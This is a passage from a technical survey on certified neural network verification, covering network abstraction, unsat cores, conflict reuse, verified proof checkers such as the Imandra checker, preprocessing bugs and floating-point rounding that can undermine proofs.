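The abstraction comes from CORA, a verification toolbox that merges neurons with similar output bounds. The paper's example network has four inputs, five hidden neurons and one output. The property is that the output is never negative when the inputs stay close to 1. Interval arithmetic shows that, for these inputs, two of the hidden neurons always output 0 and a third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11. The weight from the third neuron to the output is −5, so together the three neurons add between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output.

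The abstract network leaves out these three neurons and instead adds an unknown number from the interval [−0.55, −0.45] to the output. For any allowed input, this gives a range of possible outputs that always includes the original network's output. If no output in the range is negative, the original output is not negative either.

A checker can confirm the abstraction one layer at a time:

1. The weights and biases of the remaining neurons must match the original network.
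2. The bounds of the merged neurons must hold for every allowed input.
3. The added interval must equal the merged neurons' bounds multiplied by their outgoing weights.

This needs no search and does not depend on why CORA chose those neurons. The checker can also use exact arithmetic, because speed matters less here.

Marabou requires a fixed bias instead of an interval, so the verifier can treat the unknown number as an extra input p, with −0.55 ≤ p ≤ −0.45, and connect it directly to the output with weight 1. Marabou's usual proofs then cover the abstract network.

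The paper mistakenly gives p the range [−0.05, 0.45], which is the range of the abstract network's whole output. When all the inputs are 1, the original network outputs 0.2, but with the three neurons removed and p in the wrong range, the abstract network would output at least 0.6. Its possible outputs would exclude the true one, so a proof about the abstract network would not prove anything about the original. This mistake shows why the abstraction needs its own proof. A checker that recomputes the range of p would reject this abstraction.

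The proposed procedure first runs any fast verifier on the abstract network, without recording a proof. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the procedure tests it on the original network. If the counterexample is real, the query is satisfiable and the procedure stops. Otherwise, it restores some detail to the abstract network and tries again. It generates the two proofs only after an unsat answer, so it never spends time on proofs for attempts that fail.

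Merging neurons should reduce the number of case splits. It also reduces the number of equations, so each Farkas vector has fewer entries. But merging discards information about how the neurons depend on the inputs. In the example, the true output is 0.2 when all inputs are 1, but the interval bounds for the abstract network run from −0.05 to 0.45 and so do not prove the property by themselves. The verifier may need extra splits to recover the lost precision, which could cancel some of the savings. Elboher and colleagues describe the method as work in progress and have not yet measured which effect is larger.

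## Unsat cores and the activation patterns they point to

Trimming a proof also shows which starting clauses the proof relies on. These clauses form an unsat core, which a user can in principle read to find out why a property holds. For neural networks, however, "core" can refer to three different lists, which support different conclusions about the network.

### Clauses, constraints and phases

Duong and colleagues define an unsat core in the usual way for SAT solvers, as an unsatisfiable subset of the original clauses. That definition is of little use here, because NeuralSAT's original clauses are all tautologies and no subset of them is unsatisfiable. A useful core has to consist of something else:

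- A clause core is a set of theory clauses that contradict one another. In the two-neuron network, v4, ¬v4 ∨ v3 and ¬v4 ∨ ¬v3 form a clause core.
- A constraint core is a contradictory subset of the query's own constraints, which are the neurons' equations, the input bounds and the negated property.
- A pattern core is a set of activation literals that the theory solver can refute while the whole query stays in force. The theory clause ¬v4 ∨ ¬v3, for example, records the pattern core {v3, v4}.

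A constraint core can show that a property holds for more inputs than the user asked about. The two-neuron query for x5 ≤ 0 has eight constraints: three equations, four input bounds and x5 > 0. If x5 is positive, then x4 > x3 + 1. Since x3 is never negative, x4 is positive, so its neuron is active and x4 = x1 + x2 − 1. Also, x3 is at least −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1. Substituting both into x4 > x3 + 1 gives 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 > 3. But the left side is at most 2.5, because x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 2. This argument doesn't use x1 ≥ −1 or x2 ≥ −2, so the other six constraints are a core. The property therefore holds for all inputs with x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 2.

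### Minimal and smallest cores

A core is minimal if removing any one member makes the rest satisfiable. To prove this, it is enough to find, for each member, an assignment that satisfies all the others. In the earlier example, trimming left seven original clauses. For each clause, the table gives an assignment that satisfies the other six. Variables not listed are set to false.

| Removed clause | True variables |
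|---|---|
| c1: ¬v1 ∨ v2 | v1, v3 |
| c2: ¬v1 ∨ v3 ∨ v5 | v1, v2, v4 |
| c3: ¬v2 ∨ v4 | v1, v2, v3 |
| c4: ¬v3 ∨ ¬v4 | v1, v2, v3, v4 |
| c6: v1 ∨ v5 | none |
| c7: ¬v5 ∨ v6 | v5 |
| c8: ¬v5 ∨ ¬v6 | v5, v6 |

The seven clauses are therefore a minimal core, and they are also the smallest core of the whole formula. The only other original clause is v2 ∨ v7, and setting v7 to true satisfies it without affecting the other clauses, so every core must contain all seven.

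Other formulas have several minimal cores of different sizes. Suppose the verifier for the two-neuron network has also recorded the theory clause ¬v4, which has its own Farkas vector. Then v4 and ¬v4 form a minimal core with two members, while v4, ¬v4 ∨ v3 and ¬v4 ∨ ¬v3 still form one with three. Removing members from the larger core never produces the smaller one. Finding a smallest core is much harder than finding a minimal one, because it requires showing that no smaller set of the formula's clauses is contradictory.

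### Extracting a core

Extracting a core from a proof takes the least computation. The theory clauses that remain after trimming form a clause core. To get a constraint core, a program also lists the equations and bounds that each clause's Farkas vector uses. PDCL, the clause-learning method in PICID, extracts pattern cores in a similar way. None of this needs further solving, but the core contains everything the search used, whether or not it was necessary.

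SAT solvers can also report a core without writing a proof. The user passes the solver a list of assumptions, which are literals that it must treat as true during one run. If the run ends in a contradiction, the solver traces the contradiction back to the assumptions it used and reports them. To get a core of clauses, the user replaces each clause C with ¬s ∨ C, where s is a new switch variable for that clause, and passes all the switch variables as assumptions. The reported switches identify the clauses in the core. This takes one run, and again the core may not be minimal.

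Deletion produces a minimal core. It removes one member at a time and solves the problem again. If the remaining set is still unsatisfiable, the member stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. One pass is enough because a member that is necessary in a larger set is still necessary after others are removed. This takes one solver call per member. Each call can be a single linear program for a pattern core, but it can be a complete verification run for a constraint core.

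Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used a method that often needs fewer calls. His verifier, Planet, was an early combination of a SAT solver with linear programming, and it shortened its conflict clauses by elastic filtering, a technique from 1991 for finding contradictory subsets of linear constraints. On the two-neuron network, elastic filtering could shorten the pattern {v3, v4} as follows, writing b3 and b4 for the neurons' inputs and using the known constraints x3 ≥ 0 and x3 ≥ b3:

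1. Each phase constraint gets a slack variable, which measures how far a solution violates it. An active x3 requires x3 ≤ b3, which becomes x3 ≤ b3 + s3. In the same way, x4 ≤ b4 becomes x4 ≤ b4 + s4.
2. The linear programming solver minimises s3 + s4 while keeping x5 at 0 or more. The minimum is 0.5, with s3 = 0 and s4 = 0.5.
3. The filter sets the largest slack variable, s4, to 0. The linear program now has no solution, so {v4} is a pattern core and the learned clause is ¬v4.

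For a longer pattern, the filter repeats the last two steps until the program has no solution. (The paper prints the constraint for an active neuron with the inequality reversed, which would only repeat x3 ≥ b3.) The result may not be minimal, because the filter never checks whether an earlier choice has become unnecessary. Ehlers observed that the filtered clauses were much shorter, but he gave no numbers.

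Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *DEEPCDCL* that elastic filtering was too slow to run inside the search. In their verifier, several threads search for a counterexample while others shorten the refuted patterns and put the resulting clauses into a shared pool. They also changed the filter to make all phase constraints strict at the start. If the linear program still has a solution, the filter stops after that one call. Otherwise, a binary search locates the conflict.

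DeepCDCL uses Marabou to solve the subproblems. Liu and colleagues report that it solved 47 more unsatisfiable problems than Marabou alone, although the gain on the MNIST digit networks was only four. In a case study, Marabou explored 179 states and DeepCDCL explored 17. DeepCDCL found that {a} and {¬a, b} are infeasible, where a, b and c are the phases of three neurons, so a and b must both be false. With b false, c must be false too. But {¬a, ¬c} is also infeasible, which completes the refutation. DeepCDCL differs from Marabou in other ways, including how it splits the input range, so the short clauses probably explain only part of the speed-up.

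### The core depends on the theory solver

The more a theory solver can infer about undecided neurons, the fewer phases it needs. The table shows the proof of x5 ≤ 0 with three versions of the solver. Each row adds a constraint to those in the row above.

| Constraints on undecided neurons | Pattern cores in the proof | Highest bound on x5 |
|---|---|---|
| x3 ≥ 0 and x4 ≥ 0 | {¬v4}, {v4, ¬v3}, {v4, v3} | −0.5 |
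| also x3 ≥ −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 | {¬v4}, {v4} | −0.5 |
| also x4 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 3)/3 | the empty pattern | 0 |

The first solver has to split both neurons. After it fixes x4 as active, it can only show that x5 ≤ 1, since x3 might be 0. The second solver can use the link between x3 and the inputs, so it never needs v3. The third solver produces the earlier proof with slope 2/3, which needs no split but has zero slack. The point x1 = 1, x2 = −1, x3 = 0, x4 = 1 satisfies all of its constraints with x5 = 0. A solver that replaces x5 > 0 with x5 ≥ 0 would accept this point and have to split.

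An exact solver with unlimited time could refute any unsatisfiable query without fixing the phase of any neuron, so its only minimal pattern core would be the empty one. When v3 appears in a pattern core of such a query, the actual solver needed the phase of neuron 3 to complete its refutation, though it might not have needed it with a better relaxation.

A lemma in *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) states that a core found with relaxed neurons remains a core when exact ReLUs replace the relaxations. This is true for pattern cores, which are what Li and Li apply the lemma to, because every constraint of the query stays in force.

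For constraint cores the lemma can fail, and the third solver's proof is a counterexample. The proof uses the output equation, the relaxations of both neurons, x1 ≤ 1 and x5 > 0, but no bound on x2. If we keep only these constraints and restore the exact ReLUs, then x1 = 1 and x2 = 4 give x5 = 0.5, so the set is satisfiable and therefore not a core. The relaxation x4 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 3)/3 is valid only while x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −4 and 2, and those limits come from the four input bounds. A correct constraint core must include the bounds used to derive each relaxation. For this proof, that means all eight constraints of the query, compared with six for the proof that splits x4. A stronger relaxation can therefore require fewer phases but more constraints.

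### What a core explains

A core lists what is sufficient for one proof, which does not establish what causes the network's behaviour. With the second solver, the pattern cores mention only neuron 4, but neuron 3 still matters. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, its output of 1.5 lowers x5 from 1 to −0.5. The proof depends on neuron 3's value but not its phase, so removing the neuron because the pattern cores omit it would break the property.

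A neuron missing from one core may appear in another. Suppose x4 is a second output of the network, and a violation requires both x5 > 0 and x4 > 2. The input bounds keep x4 at or below 2, so x4's equation, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 2 and x4 > 2 form a minimal constraint core that doesn't involve neuron 3. The six constraints from the first proof are still a minimal core, and they include neuron 3. The verifier reports whichever core its search reaches first.

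The size of a pattern core is also easy to misread. One of NeuralSAT's 16-literal clauses excludes 2^62,448 total patterns, but that count makes the benefit look larger than it is. The count is enormous only because the network has 62,464 neurons. In any network, a 16-literal clause excludes one in 65,536 total patterns.

Most total patterns also match no input. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 50 neurons in its first layer. Each neuron changes phase along a flat boundary in the input space, and 50 such boundaries divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions. The layer has 2^50 patterns, about 10^15, so at most one in 475 million can occur. Excluding the impossible patterns saves work only if the search would otherwise have spent time on them.

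Duong and colleagues compared runs with and without restarts, and restarts reduced the median number of decisions by 9%. Both versions learn clauses, so the comparison doesn't show how much work clause learning saves.

### Reusing conflicts in later queries

Many tasks require a series of similar queries about one network. To find the largest perturbation that an image classifier tolerates, for example, a program runs a binary search over perturbation sizes and calls the verifier at each step. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, keep the infeasible patterns from earlier queries and reuse them when a later query allows only a subset of the earlier inputs and outputs. This is sound because any solution of the later query with such a pattern would also solve the earlier query, which has no solution with that pattern.

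The binary search sometimes moves from a smaller perturbation to a larger one, so each query inherits conflicts only from queries with a larger perturbation. Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou, with CaDiCaL handling the inherited clauses. They tested it on an MNIST network and on queries that verify a spacecraft docking controller. When a docking query timed out, the program split its input region in half and passed the conflicts to both halves.

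| Average per task | Perturbation size | Input splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Time without reuse (seconds) | 315.6 | 84.1 |
| Time with reuse (seconds) | 233.5 | 43.9 |
| Recorded conflicts | 107.4 | 7.9 |
| Branches closed or phases fixed by inherited conflicts | 8.2 | 1.7 |

These times are speed-ups of 1.35 and 1.92. On the first task, reuse also raised the number of images solved within the time limit from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. A third task was to find small sets of pixels that determine how a network classifies a traffic sign. With reuse, the search reached small sets sooner, but the final sets were only slightly smaller, averaging 844 pixels instead of 849.

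Inherited conflicts took effect rarely compared with the number recorded, likely in part because they are long. In the method Elsaleh and colleagues describe, a recorded conflict contains every decision on the refuted path and closes a later branch only if all of those phases occur there. Reducing each conflict to a pattern core first would probably make it apply more often, but would require some extra solving.

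The arithmetic proofs also remain valid, so later certified verdicts can reuse them. Tightening the input bounds cannot raise the largest value of a combined equation, so a Farkas vector that refutes a pattern for one query also refutes it for a stricter one. The later query's proof must include the old vector and any bound lemmas it depends on, because the proof checker has no access to the earlier run.

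Old certificates may fail when the network changes. Li and Li study networks that developers compress after verification, either by rounding the weights (quantization) or by removing connections (pruning). Their verifier reduces each refuted path to a minimal pattern core and checks whether the core still holds in the compressed network. If a path fixes the phases of three neurons but the first phase is enough for a contradiction, the verifier only needs to check that phase. It can also skip other paths that contain the same core.

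On quantized ACAS Xu networks, at least 90% of the cores from each proof remained valid, and in 17.4% of cases all of them did. Pruning a fifth of the connections in small MNIST networks invalidated a larger share of the cores. More than 80% remained valid in about half the cases, but at most 20% did in one case out of six. Reusing the cores made verification on average 14.1 times faster for the quantized networks and 9.2 times faster for the pruned ones. These speedups compare the tool with Li and Li's own basic solver, though, and they acknowledge that its overall performance may not be satisfactory.

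### Implications between neuron phases

Verifiers can also look for short theory clauses before they reach a contradiction. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, test each undecided neuron in both phases with a quick bound calculation. If one phase is impossible, the verifier records the other as a one-literal clause. If fixing one neuron forces the phase of another, the verifier records the implication as a two-literal clause. On the two-neuron network with NeuralSAT's bounds, testing ¬v4 gives the clause v4, and testing v4 gives the implication from v4 to v3. These are two of the three theory clauses in the original refutation.

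The verifier uses the implications to close branches and to shorten longer conflicts in stages:

1. It removes any phase that the others imply. If v1 implies v2, for example, the pattern {v1, v2, v7} shrinks to {v1, v7}.
2. It passes the remaining phases to CaDiCaL as assumptions. If they contradict the recorded clauses, the assumptions that CaDiCaL reports form a shorter pattern core.
3. If that fails, it fixes the phases one after another, starting with those that tighten the bounds most, and recalculates the bounds each time. It stops as soon as the phases fixed so far are infeasible.

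Only the last stage needs calculations on the network. A conflict that this stage leaves unchanged may not be minimal with respect to the bound calculation, although Davis and Wu state that it is. The stage tests only sets that begin with the first phase in the chosen order. If the order is v1, v2, v3 and {v2, v3} is already infeasible, the procedure tests {v1}, {v1, v2} and {v1, v2, v3}, and returns all three phases. The conflict is still correct, but making it minimal would require a deletion pass.

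Davis and Wu added the method to Marabou, which already learned clauses with PDCL, and to α,β-CROWN, which had its own way of turning refuted branches into constraints.

| Verifier and benchmark | Unsat verdicts before | Unsat verdicts after |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 |
| Marabou, MNIST | 102 | 137 |
| Marabou, SafeNLP | 242 | 266 |
| α,β-CROWN, three CIFAR benchmarks | 274 | 279 |
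| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 |

The gains are large for Marabou and small for α,β-CROWN, which already solved most of its problems. With the method, Marabou solved 575 satisfiable SafeNLP queries, down from 596. Davis and Wu attribute the drop to chance, since the method changes the search order and may reach a counterexample later. The comparison tests all parts of the method together, so it does not show how much the shorter conflicts contribute. In a certified verifier, every implication would also need an arithmetic certificate, which could offset some of the time saved.

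### Activation patterns as specifications

When a query is unsatisfiable without any assumed activation pattern, its smallest pattern core can always be empty. This changes when the user wants to know which pattern guarantees a certain output. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) proposes specifying properties with activation patterns instead of small boxes around known inputs. Such a property states that every input with a given pattern belongs to a given class, and a verifier checks it by looking for an input that has the pattern but belongs to another class. Without the pattern, this query is satisfiable because the network assigns some inputs to other classes. A minimal pattern core therefore contains at least one phase, even with an exact solver, and it describes the network as well as the solver.

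*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents three algorithms for finding such minimal patterns. The basic one, deletion, starts from a pattern that the inputs of one class share, frees one neuron at a time, and uses Marabou to check whether the property still holds. The result is minimal, but a network with 300 neurons can require 300 verification runs. Geng and colleagues therefore also developed a version based on random sampling. A third version uses adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the network misclassifies them, to guess which neurons are essential, and calls the verifier only at the end.

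Dropping neurons from a specification makes it cover more inputs. Geng and colleagues show this on a two-dimensional slice of an ACAS Xu network, in the region where the network advises a weak left turn. Boxes around three reference points covered 4.23% of the region. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36%, and removing unnecessary neurons raised this to 32.43%.

Geng and colleagues also suggest that a minimal pattern shows which neurons are responsible for the network's robustness. This result is weaker than the coverage figures because, if two neurons always change phase together, a minimal pattern contains at most one of them, and the order of deletion decides which. The other neuron may have just as much influence on the output. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, they could only estimate the pattern because verification was too slow, and their evidence is heat maps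 in which the selected neurons correspond to visible features. *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) takes a similar approach to the neurons used in a robustness proof, averaging each neuron's gradient over the input region to show which pixels affect it. Such images can suggest what a neuron responds to, but testing whether it is responsible for a prediction would require changing the neuron and observing the output.

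### Explaining a single prediction

A user may also want to know why the network gave a particular input its class. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) start with a query that fixes every feature to its value in that input and requires a different class. This query is unsatisfiable because the network gives each input only one class. An explanation is a weaker condition on the features that still guarantees the original class.

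An unsat core provides one such condition by listing features whose values are sufficient, so the other features can vary freely. Reducing the list takes additional solver calls, and the resulting region is always box-shaped. Craig interpolation instead derives a formula over the input features from the proof of unsatisfiability. The values at the chosen point imply this formula, which still rules out every other class. Interpolation needs only one unsatisfiability query and can express relations between features, such as 2x1 + x3 > 0, but the formula can be long and hard to read.

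Both methods slow down on deep networks because of the number of possible phases. Kolárik and colleagues therefore fix selected neurons in the phase they have at the chosen point, which removes the case splits on those neurons. To keep the explanation correct, they add the conditions for these phases. Suppose a neuron's input is 2x1 + x3 and the point is (1, 1, 3). The input is then 5, so the neuron is active, and the explanation has to include 2x1 + x3 > 0. Fixing more neurons makes the problem easier to solve but can restrict the explanation to a smaller region.

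The method chooses which neurons to fix by comparing the point with a nearby adversarial example. It leaves neurons free if their phases differ between the two inputs, since they may matter for the boundary between the classes, and fixes the rest. In one set of experiments with a different encoding of the network, fixing neurons solved problems that had otherwise timed out. However, the phases in such an explanation are partly the user's choice. A neuron can appear because the method fixed it to save time, even if its phase has no effect on the class.

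### Unsat cores for debugging

Duong and colleagues suggest that cores could also help users debug a network or a property. They point to tools that use unsat cores to find inconsistencies in software specifications, but do not report testing the idea on neural networks. The later studies of cores measure running time, conflict reuse, or the coverage and size of explanations. None tests whether a core helps a person find a mistake.

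Constraint cores seem better suited to this task than pattern cores, which depend heavily on the relaxation. They can reliably expose a contradictory input condition. If a constraint core leaves out the output condition, the input condition must be contradictory, because a network gives an output for every input and its equations therefore can't rule any input out. Suppose a user mistakenly swaps two limits and requires x1 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ −1. The verifier then returns "unsat" for every property, including false ones, and a proof checker accepts the result. A minimal core consisting of just these two bounds would reveal the error.

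## What a checked proof leaves to trust

An accepted proof shows that a particular list of equations, bounds and ReLU constraints has no solution. To rely on a deployed network, a user must also assume that the checker did not accept an invalid proof because of a bug, that the list describes the network that actually runs, that rounding on the target hardware does not change the answer, and that the property expresses what the user meant. Researchers have made the most progress on making the checker reliable.

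### The trusted base of each checker

A checker's trusted base is the software that must work correctly for an accepted proof to be valid. It never includes the verifier, but otherwise differs a good deal between checkers.

| Checker | Arithmetic | Proved correct | Software to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's checker | floating point | no | its C++ code, including the ReLU rules |
| Carcara | exact fractions | no | its Rust code for each Alethe rule |
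| APTPchecker | floating point | no | about 800 lines of its own code, plus Gurobi |
| Imandra checker | exact fractions | yes, for proofs without bound lemmas | the theorem prover Imandra, the OCaml compiler and an arithmetic library |

Marabou's own checker rounds its arithmetic, as the verifier does. If the largest value of a combined equation is exactly 0, the vector proves nothing, but rounding could turn the computed value into −10⁻¹⁶, and the checker would then accept the vector. The 2022 experiments could not have revealed such a case, because Isac and colleagues used cvc5 to recheck only the leaves that the checker had rejected.

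Carcara calculates with exact fractions, so the remaining risk is a programming error in one of its rules. A user who distrusts Carcara can reconstruct Alethe proofs in the proof assistants Coq and Isabelle.

With APTPchecker, nearly all the trust rests on Gurobi, which solves the leaves again. Tsao and Talbot warn in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that solvers of this kind may compromise soundness because they use floating-point numbers. A single leaf wrongly reported as infeasible is enough to certify a false property. The stabilisation step is even more vulnerable, because a slightly wrong bound there can fix a neuron in the wrong phase for every leaf. Replacing Gurobi with a solver that logs its search so that a verified checker can check it would remove this risk but would be slower, and nobody has measured by how much on these problems.

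### The theorem behind the Imandra checker

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, rewrote Marabou's checker in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. The program that runs is therefore the same program that the proof is about. Their main theorem says:

If check_tree(A, u, l, C, T) returns true, then no x satisfies Ax = 0, l ≤ x ≤ u and every ReLU constraint in C.

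Here A holds the equations, u and l are the upper and lower bounds, and T is Marabou's proof tree, with a Farkas vector at every leaf. The proof of the theorem has to show that a valid vector rules out every solution at its leaf, and that each split keeps every solution in at least one branch.

For the leaves, Desmartin and colleagues restate the Farkas lemma with polynomials. They write each equation as p(x) = 0 and each bound as q(x) ≥ 0, so x1 ≤ 1 becomes 1 − x1 ≥ 0. A certificate is a sum of the p's, with any multipliers, and the q's, with nonnegative multipliers, in which every variable cancels and a negative constant remains.

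For the clause ¬v4 ∨ v3 of the two-neuron network, the vector (−1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) gives these sums:

equations: x1 + b3 − 0.5b4 − 1.5

bounds: (1 − x1) + (0 − b3) + 0.5(b4 − 0)

total: −0.5

The checker reads only the vector from the proof and computes the multipliers for the bounds itself, by the same cancellation that PICID uses for Alethe.

The lemma now has a short proof. At a solution, every p is 0 and every q is at least 0, so the total is at least 0. But the total is a negative constant, so a solution and a certificate cannot both exist. With its supporting lemmas, the proof takes nearly 200 lines in Imandra. Earlier machine-checked proofs of the matrix form depend on large matrix libraries, and Desmartin and colleagues found that polynomials suit Imandra's automation better. They did not need the other half of the Farkas lemma, which guarantees that every contradictory set has a certificate,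 because the checker would reject a proof if a certificate were missing.

At a split on a neuron, one child gets b ≤ 0 and f = 0, and the other gets b ≥ 0 and a = 0. The checker confirms that C contains the neuron's ReLU constraint, so every solution of the parent satisfies at least one child's constraints. The theorem also covers splits on a single variable, such as x1 ≤ 0.5 and x1 ≥ 0.5. Induction over the tree then extends the result from the leaves to the root.

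The paper's lemma for ReLU splits is false as printed. For the active child, it sets the upper bound of b to 0, where the code sets the lower bound. With the printed bound, b = 1, f = 1, a = 0 fits neither child. Imandra proved a statement about the code, so the misprint does not affect the checker.

The theorem does not extend to Marabou's bound lemmas, which the researchers have implemented in Imandra but not yet certified as sound. In the published code, the function that checks a leaf ignores these lemmas. If a vector depends on one, the function tests it against the older, looser bounds and rejects it, which is safe but makes the proof useless. The checker also has no resolution steps, so it cannot read PICID's learned clauses. Verified checkers for LRAT proofs already exist, and combining one with the polynomial Farkas lemma would be a natural way to cover both the resolution steps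 and the leaf checks.

Even with a complete theorem, the user would still have to trust Imandra. Recent work on the proof assistant Lean suggests how little a user can be left to trust. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to 17 million lines. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which are formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. Desmartin and colleagues see no obstacle in principle to repeating their work in Lean, where a network checker could benefit from the same tools.

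### What the verified checker costs

Desmartin and colleagues tested their checker on networks for vehicle collision avoidance and robot navigation. Both checkers accepted every proof.

| Benchmark | ReLU neurons | Proofs | Solving (seconds) | C++ checker (seconds) | Imandra checker (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 137 | 276 | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

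The paper reports a slowdown of 4.56 to 4.76 times, but this compares the Imandra checker with solving and ordinary checking together. Against the C++ checker alone, the factors are roughly 8,000 and 900. For a user, the whole process, from query to checked proof, takes between five and six times as long. Checking takes up most of that time, although it is supposed to be quick compared with solving.

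The slowdown comes partly from exact fractions and partly from storing vectors as lists, where reaching the thousandth entry means stepping through the 999 before it. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, had already tried storing only the nonzero entries in a search tree, which was faster but harder to reason about. Their list version was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker on ACAS Xu proofs, though no proof took more than 40 minutes. The much larger slowdowns in the later tests come from different benchmarks, on which the C++ checker had almost no work to do.

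The later tests also favoured small proofs. The researchers switched off Marabou's bound lemmas and excluded 17 of the collision-avoidance proofs and 33 of the 213 robot proofs because they were 5 megabytes or larger. Bound lemmas are essential for larger queries, so the verified checker cannot yet replace Marabou's own checker.

### Verifying the verifier instead

If a verifier were proved correct, its verdicts would need no certificates. Desmartin and colleagues considered such a proof nearly infeasible for a mature tool such as Marabou, a complex library that runs on several platforms. A more modest option is to write a new verifier inside a proof assistant. *The Rocq-NN-Roll Prover*, by Andrei Aleksandrov, Malte Jackisch and Kim Völlinger, was accepted at the 2026 Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV). It verifies networks in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly named Coq, and handles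 hyperproperties, which compare several runs of one network.

*Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq* (Aleksandrov and Völlinger, 2023) defines functions made of linear pieces, builds ReLU as an example, and gives a verified procedure that turns a whole network into one such function. Users can then reason about the pieces with Coq's tools for linear arithmetic.

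A program that writes out every piece of such a representation needs one for each activation pattern that some input produces, which can mean more than two million for the first layer of an ACAS Xu network alone. Marabou and α,β-CROWN avoid this by discarding many patterns at once. A verified verifier could use the same shortcuts, but each one would need its own correctness proof before anyone could use it. With certificates, a developer can add an untested shortcut, and the worst outcome is a rejected proof.

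The estimate that a mature verifier is out of reach quickly became outdated, though. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify the code of the Signal Protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. The agents wrote more than six million lines of Lean in four weeks, and the proofs apply to the compiled code. Human experts reviewed every formal statement of what the code should do. When the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, the system proved that both versions were insecure.

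A similar effort to prove a neural network verifier correct now looks possible, but the fastest verifiers call GPU libraries and commercial solvers whose source code may not be available. Developers also change these verifiers every year, so each release would need a new proof. A certificate from an old release stays valid even when the program changes.

### From the network file to the equations

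Proofs in these formats do not refer to a Python program or a chip. A developer exports the trained network to a file, usually in ONNX format. The verifier parses the file, combines the network with the property, and simplifies the result to get the equations. PICID's proofs start only from these equations. Carcara compares a proof's assumptions with a problem file, but that file is also a translation of the network. If the verifier swapped two weights while parsing, the same error would appear in both the proof and the problem file, and the comparison would not reveal it.

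APTPchecker leaves less to trust because it reads the weights from the network file. If the verifier misread them, the checker solves the leaves for the correct network and probably finds one with a solution. Only the checker's own parser must then be trusted to read the weights correctly. Marabou's proof trees come with their own copy of the equations, so the Imandra theorem applies to that copy, whether or not it matches the network file.

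A bug in preprocessing can lead a checker to accept a proof of a false property. In the queries of Desmartin and colleagues, l and u include bounds on the neurons inside the network, which preprocessing computes by propagating the input ranges through the layers. The theorem treats these bounds as given. In the two-neuron network, the correct bound is b4 ≤ 2. If a bug produces b4 ≤ 0.8 instead, the output appears to be at most −1, and Marabou can prove the property x5 ≤ −0.9 with valid Farkas vectors. The property is false because the true maximum is −0.5, but every checker that starts from these bounds accepts the proof.

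In principle, this is easy to fix by having the proof start from the input ranges alone and derive each internal bound. Deriving b4 ≤ 2 took a single nonzero multiplier. Until tools do this, a user can run the network on random inputs and test whether the recorded values satisfy the equations and bounds. About 9% of the inputs in the example violate b4 ≤ 0.8, so a few dozen runs would almost certainly reveal the bug. The test is much less likely to catch a bound that fails only in a tiny part of the input space.

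Marabou sometimes finds a contradiction during preprocessing and returns "unsat" immediately, and Desmartin and colleagues had no proofs for those queries. These queries should be among the easiest to certify, since propagating a few bounds was enough to settle them. A user who insists on certificates currently has to treat them as unanswered.

Gummersbach, Völlinger and Aleksandrov (2025) addressed the first step of the translation by building a converter that brings a trained network into Coq and formally proving it correct. They describe it as the first such converter for a theorem prover. It is meant for verification inside Coq, and Marabou and PICID would need something similar for their own equations.

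### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

All the proofs so far treat the network as a function on real numbers. A deployed network rounds after almost every operation, so it can violate a property that has a correct proof.

A network with a single neuron computes y = ReLU(x1 + x2), where x1 is between 0 and 0.1 and x2 is between 0 and 0.2. The property y ≤ 0.3 holds in exact arithmetic, and its certificate adds the two upper bounds. But a program that runs the network in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic can violate the property, because it computes 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, which is larger than its stored value for 0.3.

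The order of operations also matters. With a third input of at most 0.3 and the property y ≤ 0.6, adding from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding the last two numbers first gives 0.6. Parallel hardware and optimised libraries determine the order, so the same weights can satisfy a property on one machine and violate it on another.

An excess this small rarely matters by itself, but an attacker can search for inputs or build networks where it does. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to find adversarial inputs for networks that a verifier had declared robust. In the same year, Zombori and colleagues built networks for which a verifier's own rounding errors lead to a wrong verdict. An exact checker protects against the second attack because it rejects a certificate that works only with rounding.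 It does not help when the certificate is correct for the real-valued function but the deployed program computes something different.

Whether a departure from exact arithmetic matters depends on the slack in the proof. For the property x5 ≤ 0 of the two-neuron network, the proof with slope 2/3 shows only that x5 is at most 0, while the proof that splits on x4 shows that it is at most −0.5. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can change the output of this small network by a few millionths at most. The split proof therefore covers the deployed network too, but the slope proof does not, because an exact output of 0 could become slightly positive. Both proofs are valid, so a checker that only accepts or rejects would not show the user this difference.

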